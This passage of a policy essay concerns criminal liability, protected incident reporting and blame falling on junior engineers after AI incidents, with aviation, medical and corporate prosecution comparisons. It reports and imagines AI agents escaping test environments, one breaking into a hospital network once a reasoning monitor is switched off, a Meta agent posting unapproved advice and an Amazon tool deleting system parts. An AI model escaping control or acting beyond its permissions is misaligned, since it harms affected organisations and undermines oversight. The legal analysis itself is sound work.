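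But liability can also make people document more. Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?* found that 60 of its 100 respondents were documenting incidents clearly to reduce their liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Liability Risks Spur Policy Changes at 93% of Organizations* reports that 93% of organizations in a survey of more than 1,800 decision makers by the internet company Fastly had changed their policies because of these risks. According to Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2025), 41% were involving security officers more in board-level decisions, and 38% were checking security disclosures more closely. Fortune (2025) questioned whether such changes made anyone safer or merely satisfied regulators. In BlackFog's survey, 41% said boards were taking security more seriously, but only 10% said they had received more money for it.

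These findings are compatible because a written warning protects its sender while exposing its recipient to liability. For example, the head of safety testing might write to her chief technology officer that one week is too short to test the office agent. If the agent then attacks a hospital, her memo is her best defence and also the best evidence that the chief technology officer knew of the danger. She therefore wants to send the warning by email, whereas the chief technology officer may ask her to discuss it in person.

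A knowledge requirement spares officers who make honest mistakes, but it worsens the conflict between liability and candour, because an officer is safer when nobody warns her in writing. The requirement therefore weakens deterrence for officers who keep themselves badly informed, and it reduces what the company learns.

One remedy is to make the records compulsory, like the written reports before a restart, but staff may then write reports that contain nothing useful.

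The other remedy is to protect some of what people write from use in court. A 2005 federal statute lets American hospitals keep analyses of their errors out of court, while the patient's medical records remain available as evidence. A similar rule for AI could protect a team's discussion of why an agent escaped, but not the logs of what it did or the warnings staff sent beforehand. Prosecutors would lose some candid evidence of what officers understood, but much of it might never be written without the protection.

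### Protected reports in aviation and medicine

Airlines have used protected reporting for longer than any other industry. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

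In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme that offered pilots limited immunity if they reported their mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing anything. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 by the late 2010s.

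Denmark offers a clearer comparison because its law changed at one moment. In 2001 its parliament protected people in aviation from punishment for mistakes they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence, and made it an offence not to report. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Controllers cannot have made 65 times as many mistakes, so nearly all the additional reports must be of mistakes that they would previously have kept to themselves. Because the law introduced immunity and the duty to report together, we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed.

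Medicine has had less success. Around 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced a safety programme in its hospitals that kept reports out of disciplinary proceedings unless they concerned crimes or deliberately unsafe acts. The number of reported events rose roughly thirtyfold, according to the programme's founders, though the programme also brought training and better methods of investigation. Yet in 2012 federal inspectors found that American hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. In most of the missed cases, staff had not realised that they should report the event, a problem that immunity cannot fix.

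Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and cockpit warnings also improved, so the increase in reports may not be the cause. The reports do at least give other airlines a chance to learn of a mistake before they repeat it, which TWA's pilots did not have.

### A safe harbour for AI incidents

Much of what outsiders know about the AI incidents of 2026 came from the companies responsible. Hugging Face would have discovered the intrusion into its systems anyway, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the message board in May or the alert in June. A prosecutor who wanted to charge the staff who dismissed that alert would start with a report their employer chose to publish. If such reports led to charges, other companies' lawyers would probably advise them to publish less.

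Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that many incidents may never become public, according to Liu. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR urged companies and the government to disclose more about agents' unwanted behaviour, and that several senators supported him. Hawley called for stricter liability at the same hearing. His bill with Murphy, as MeriTalk describes it, does not protect people who report promptly.

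A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes a penalty for someone who meets certain conditions, such as reporting within 72 hours. Suppose an engineer's careless setting lets an agent out of its test environment, and nobody outside the company notices. If the authorities learn of it, there is a 50% chance that they will penalise her carelessness, which would be as bad for her as losing $1 million. Reporting therefore costs her $500,000 on average. If she stays silent, there is only a 10% chance that they will find out, so silence costs her $50,000 on average. To make reporting the better choice for her, the law must add a penalty for concealment that she is certain to receive if they find out. The table shows how large it must be.

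| Rule | Chance of discovery if she stays silent | Penalty needed for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 10% | $4.5 million |
| Half the penalty for prompt reports | 10% | $2 million |
| No penalty for prompt reports | 10% | None |
| No safe harbour | 50% | $500,000 |

The standard objection to safe harbours is that waiving the penalty weakens the incentive to be careful. The loss of deterrence is small, however, when discovery is unlikely. If the penalty is $500,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, an engineer who would otherwise stay silent faces an expected penalty of $50,000. The waiver gives up that much deterrence and gains a report. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the waiver would give up $250,000 of deterrence for information that the authorities might well have received anyway.

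The law should therefore give the most protection to people who report near misses that only insiders can see, such as an agent that reaches the internet and does no damage, and much less to people who report a break-in that the victim will probably notice. Aviation similarly excludes accidents from protection. Under this approach, the staff who found the message board in June could have reported it without fear, but a report in late July would not have protected whoever approved the restart. The safe harbour should also exclude anyone who acted deliberately or lied in the report, and a manager should not be able to use it to excuse the same failure every few months.

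NASA's experience suggests that the reports should go to a body that does not prosecute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could receive them, since it already works on AI standards and has no power to punish anyone. It would find it much harder than NASA to hide who had reported. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same clearance, but only a few companies could have run a hacking test with 10,000 agents, and others in the industry would guess which one it was. Removing names would not be enough to protect staff, so they would need a legal guarantee that prosecutors could not use their reports against them.

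## Blame falling on junior staff

Many of the people who would file protected reports are junior engineers and researchers. They need the protection partly because prosecutors may find them easier to convict than their managers, even under a law aimed at managers. Murphy wants to hold "corporations and executives" accountable for AI agents, according to MeriTalk, but engineers might be the first held liable under his bill.

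### Why junior staff are easier to blame

Suppose a frontier developer spends a weekend testing how well an AI agent can hack. Monitoring software reads the agent's reasoning and pauses the test whenever something looks suspicious. The chief technology officer wants the results by Monday. On Friday evening the head of research sees that the pauses are delaying the test, so he tells an engineer to switch the monitor off. The engineer knows that an earlier agent tried to escape the test environment, but she does as he says. On Sunday the agent breaks into a hospital's network.

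When knowledge is divided among staff, as it was before the Hugging Face break-in, managers tend to be the best protected from blame. Suppose an engineer switches off a monitor after the head of research gives her an instruction by phone. The company's logs contain her username and the minute she did it. The head of research may remember his instruction differently, and the chief technology officer can truthfully say that nobody mentioned a monitor to her.

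The company may also benefit from blaming an employee, because customers worry less about one careless employee than about a faulty product. In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer who had consulted it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and said the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or checking further.

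Amazon similarly blamed user error for a 13-hour outage in December 2025, and called the involvement of its AI coding tool a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The tool had reportedly decided to delete and recreate part of the system it was working on. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document about a later series of incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it.

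Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, attributed several escapes by AI agents during tests his company oversaw to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended. These explanations may be accurate but incomplete. An investigator can usually find out who misconfigured a control, but will have more difficulty establishing who left that person too little time to check it.

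Federal prosecutors give companies a further reason to name people. A 2015 Justice Department policy required companies that wanted credit for cooperating to identify everyone involved in the misconduct, whatever their rank. Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general who wrote it, did not want companies to offer up "the vice president in charge of going to jail". But the law professor Brandon Garrett points out in *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (2016) that prosecutors depend on the company's own investigation to learn who did what. They may therefore be unable to tell whether the company has named the most responsible people or only some expendable ones.

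Prosecutors also make deals with individuals. These should shift blame towards senior staff, because a junior employee can get a lighter sentence by testifying against her boss. However, the engineer in the example never spoke to the chief technology officer, so she can testify only about the head of research. A jury may also disbelieve such witnesses, as Richard Scrushy's acquittal suggests.

### The moral crumple zone

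Blame can fall on the wrong person even if nobody is trying to shift it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it results from how the system divides control between people and machines.

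One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water directly, so the operators relied on an indirect reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe.

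Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. She suggests this was partly because the public didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. If she is right, prosecutors should wait for a technical investigation before deciding whom to charge over an escaped AI agent.

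Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the press, and does not show that courts make the same mistake. But its warning applies to companies that rely on a human to supervise AI agents. Research that Elish cites found that pilots become less alert as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. One engineer cannot follow the reasoning of thousands of agents, but a prosecutor could still argue that she neglected her duty if her job description includes supervising them.

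### Four prosecutions after disasters and frauds

Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, comes closest to Elish's description. The car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have stopped the car, but Uber's system switched it off while the car was driving itself. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

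Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Nobody else at Uber faced charges. The conviction is defensible, because her job was to watch the road and she was looking away from it. It is harder to justify examining her attention so closely without asking whether the managers who relied on it had also committed a crime.

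Volkswagen's engineers had much more control over what went wrong. They wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. One of them, James Liang, took part in the fraud for years. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and helped American prosecutors, who asked for at most three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to DW. The judge gave him 40 months and fined him $200,000. Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* reports that the judge said he hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives.

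Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's emissions compliance office in Michigan, also pleaded guilty, and the same judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. FBI agents had arrested Schmidt at Miami airport after a holiday, but most of the other suspects stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. They included Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, whom an American grand jury indicted in 2018. His trial in Germany opened in September 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. In May 2025 a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. Liang and Schmidt deserved punishment, but they received it years before their superiors partly because American prosecutors could reach them.

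Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Prosecutors charged a mid-level employee, Mark Forkner, the model's chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration over pilot training. They accused him of hiding a change to the system so that airlines would not need simulator training. A requirement for that training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane. Forkner said he had not known about the change. In March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

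Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, although the company had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over the same deception. Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* reports that one juror saw mainly a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". A former federal safety engineer, quoted in AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, called Forkner "a small tooth on a small cog", though "certainly not innocent". Boeing's settlement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million, and later paid $1 million to settle a civil case with the SEC.

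The Deepwater Horizon prosecutions achieved even less. The 2010 oil rig explosion killed 11 workers. Prosecutors accused BP's two supervisors on board, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, of botching a pressure test and charged each with 22 counts of manslaughter. Courts threw out half the counts because they relied on a law about running ships, which did not cover the supervisors' work. The government dropped the rest after deciding it could not show gross negligence, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*.

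That left a misdemeanour pollution charge. Vidrine pleaded guilty and received ten months' probation, while Kaluza went to trial and the jury acquitted him. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, the highest-ranking BP executive charged, of playing down the size of the spill. Kurt Mix, an engineer, had his conviction for mishandling evidence overturned and later pleaded guilty to a minor charge. BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter. Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016) reports that prosecutors charged nobody in BP's onshore chain of command for the well and that no individual went to jail.

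Vasquez, Liang, Schmidt and Vidrine pleaded guilty, while juries acquitted Forkner and Kaluza. People with weak defences are more likely to plead guilty, so this does not prove that those who did would have been acquitted at trial. But juries seem willing to listen when a mid-level defendant argues that the failure went far beyond him. A law that makes such people easy to charge could therefore put them through years of anxiety and produce few convictions.

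### How often prosecutors charge individuals

Brandon Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors let companies avoid conviction in return for conditions such as fines and reforms. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with only 104 of these companies, or 34%. In most cases, they charged nobody at the company, junior or senior.

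Of the 414 people charged, 26 were chief executives, 28 were chief financial officers, 13 were presidents and 59 were vice-presidents. Together they made up at most 30% of the defendants, and most of the rest were middle managers. Companies have many more middle managers than senior executives, so these figures are not proof that middle managers took the blame for their superiors. If the 26 chief executives came from different companies, prosecutors charged the chief executive at a quarter of the companies where they charged anyone.

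Many of these prosecutions failed or led to no prison time. Garrett counted 266 guilty pleas and 42 convictions at trial, but courts dismissed the charges against 52 people before trial and acquitted 11. Appeals courts later reversed nine convictions. Only 128 of the 308 people convicted went to prison, for an average of 40 months. Garrett concludes that prosecuting individuals cannot replace prosecuting companies, and that charging the company may be best when low-level employees committed a serious offence. His data cover only companies that avoided conviction, so they exclude cases like Volkswagen and BP, in which the company pleaded guilty.

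### The case for keeping engineers liable

Supporters of a broad law can point out that the engineer often understands a danger best. In the weekend test, she knows about the earlier escape attempt, but the chief technology officer may not. If the law exempts everyone below the top, the head of research can tell the engineer that she has nothing to worry about, and she loses one of her best reasons to refuse. Liang's case is an even stronger argument against a general exemption, because Volkswagen could not have cheated without engineers who knew what the software was for.

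A junior employee who refuses, however, may lose her job and shares, and if she is in the United States on a work visa, she may have to leave within about two months. It seems unfair to require her to take this risk when the law imposes almost no duties on the executive who set the deadline.

Exempting junior staff from liability would have partly offsetting effects on investigations. Prosecutors could no longer offer a junior engineer leniency in return for her testimony, but she could no longer refuse to testify on the grounds of self-incrimination, because she would have committed no crime.

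Courts generally do not accept "I was told to" as a defence. The Model Penal Code gives soldiers a defence if they did not know that an order was unlawful, but it has no equivalent for employees. Duress requires a threat of violence, so a threat of dismissal does not count. Schmidt told the judge that managers and a company lawyer had approved what he said to a regulator, but he still received the maximum sentence.

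An order can also help the engineer's defense or reduce her sentence. If the head of research tells her that another team has a replacement monitor running, and she believes him, she may not have consciously disregarded any risk. If she is convicted, American federal guidelines recommend less prison for someone who played a minor part in a crime.

### Drafting limits tested on one engineer

The table shows how five possible protections would apply to the weekend test if the law made it a crime to disable a safeguard recklessly or to order someone else to do so.

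| Protection | Engineer | Head of research | Chief technology officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably guilty | Guilty if prosecutors can prove the phone call | Probably not guilty |
| Only officers are liable | Not guilty | Depends on his title | Probably not guilty |
| Only people with authority to prevent the danger are liable | Not guilty, unless she could stop tests herself | Guilty if prosecutors can prove the phone call | Probably not guilty |
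| A senior officer must sign the safety certificate herself | Guilty of the reckless act, but signs nothing | As with no protection | Risks perjury if she certifies the monitor without asking about it |
| Whistleblowers have protection | Probably guilty, but the company may not punish her for reporting | As with no protection | As with no protection |
| A recorded objection is a defence | Not guilty if she objected first | Guilty, with written evidence | Guilty if she confirmed the order knowing of the danger |

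A law that covers only officers is the simplest, but it might leave nobody guilty, because the chief technology officer did not know about the monitor and the company could give the head of research a title that the law does not mention. State prosecutors could still charge the engineer with an older crime such as reckless endangerment. An officers-only law works better with a duty to take reasonable steps and a map of who is responsible for what, as in British banking.

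Like the responsible officer doctrine, a test of authority depends on power instead of titles. Drafters would need to define authority as more than the physical ability to act. The engineer could have left the monitor on, but the head of research could then have asked a colleague to switch it off. The engineer should count as having authority only if she could have kept the monitor running, or stopped the test, despite his objection. Even this definition would be awkward for a company that sensibly lets any engineer stop a dangerous test, because all its engineers would then have authority. The law could avoid this by specifying that the power to stop tests in an emergency does not amount to authority on its own.

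A ban on delegating the signature closes the gap in SB 1047's first version, which did not specify who had to sign the pre-training certificate. If the chief technology officer has to certify that monitors cover every hacking test, she has to find out whether they do. But she may respond by making the engineer sign an internal statement first. Many companies began collecting such statements from lower managers after Sarbanes-Oxley. They can be useful evidence of what the officer was told, but the law should not let her use them as an excuse if she had reason to doubt them.

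Whistleblower protection helps the engineer only if she reports. California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report certain dangers, if their job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. The engineer who runs the test probably qualifies, but a colleague who maintains the servers may not. Legal protection may also fail to reassure staff. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they said the dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). A regulator is also unlikely to answer on a Friday evening, when the engineer has to decide what to do.

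A defence for recorded objections would help a junior employee who warns in writing that a test is too dangerous to run unmonitored, then switches the monitor off anyway. Without that defence, her warning would be strong evidence that she was reckless, and she would be easier to convict than a less careful colleague who said nothing.

German law has a similar rule for civil servants. An official who thinks an order is unlawful must object to her immediate superior and, if he insists, to the next superior. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it, unless it is recognisably criminal or violates human dignity. A rule for frontier developers should not oblige the engineer to obey, but it could require her to take her objection to a second superior. She would write to the head of research and then to the chief technology officer,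 who could no longer say that nobody had told her about the monitor.

Before the engineer acted on the order, the objection would have to describe the danger and reach someone who could cancel the order. Otherwise, staff might attach a standard warning to every task, and managers would stop reading the warnings. The defence should not cover someone who knows harm is practically certain, or who helps to hide it afterwards, so it would not have protected Liang. An engineer who understood the danger and switched the monitor off without objecting would also remain liable, though a court should take the order into account when sentencing her.
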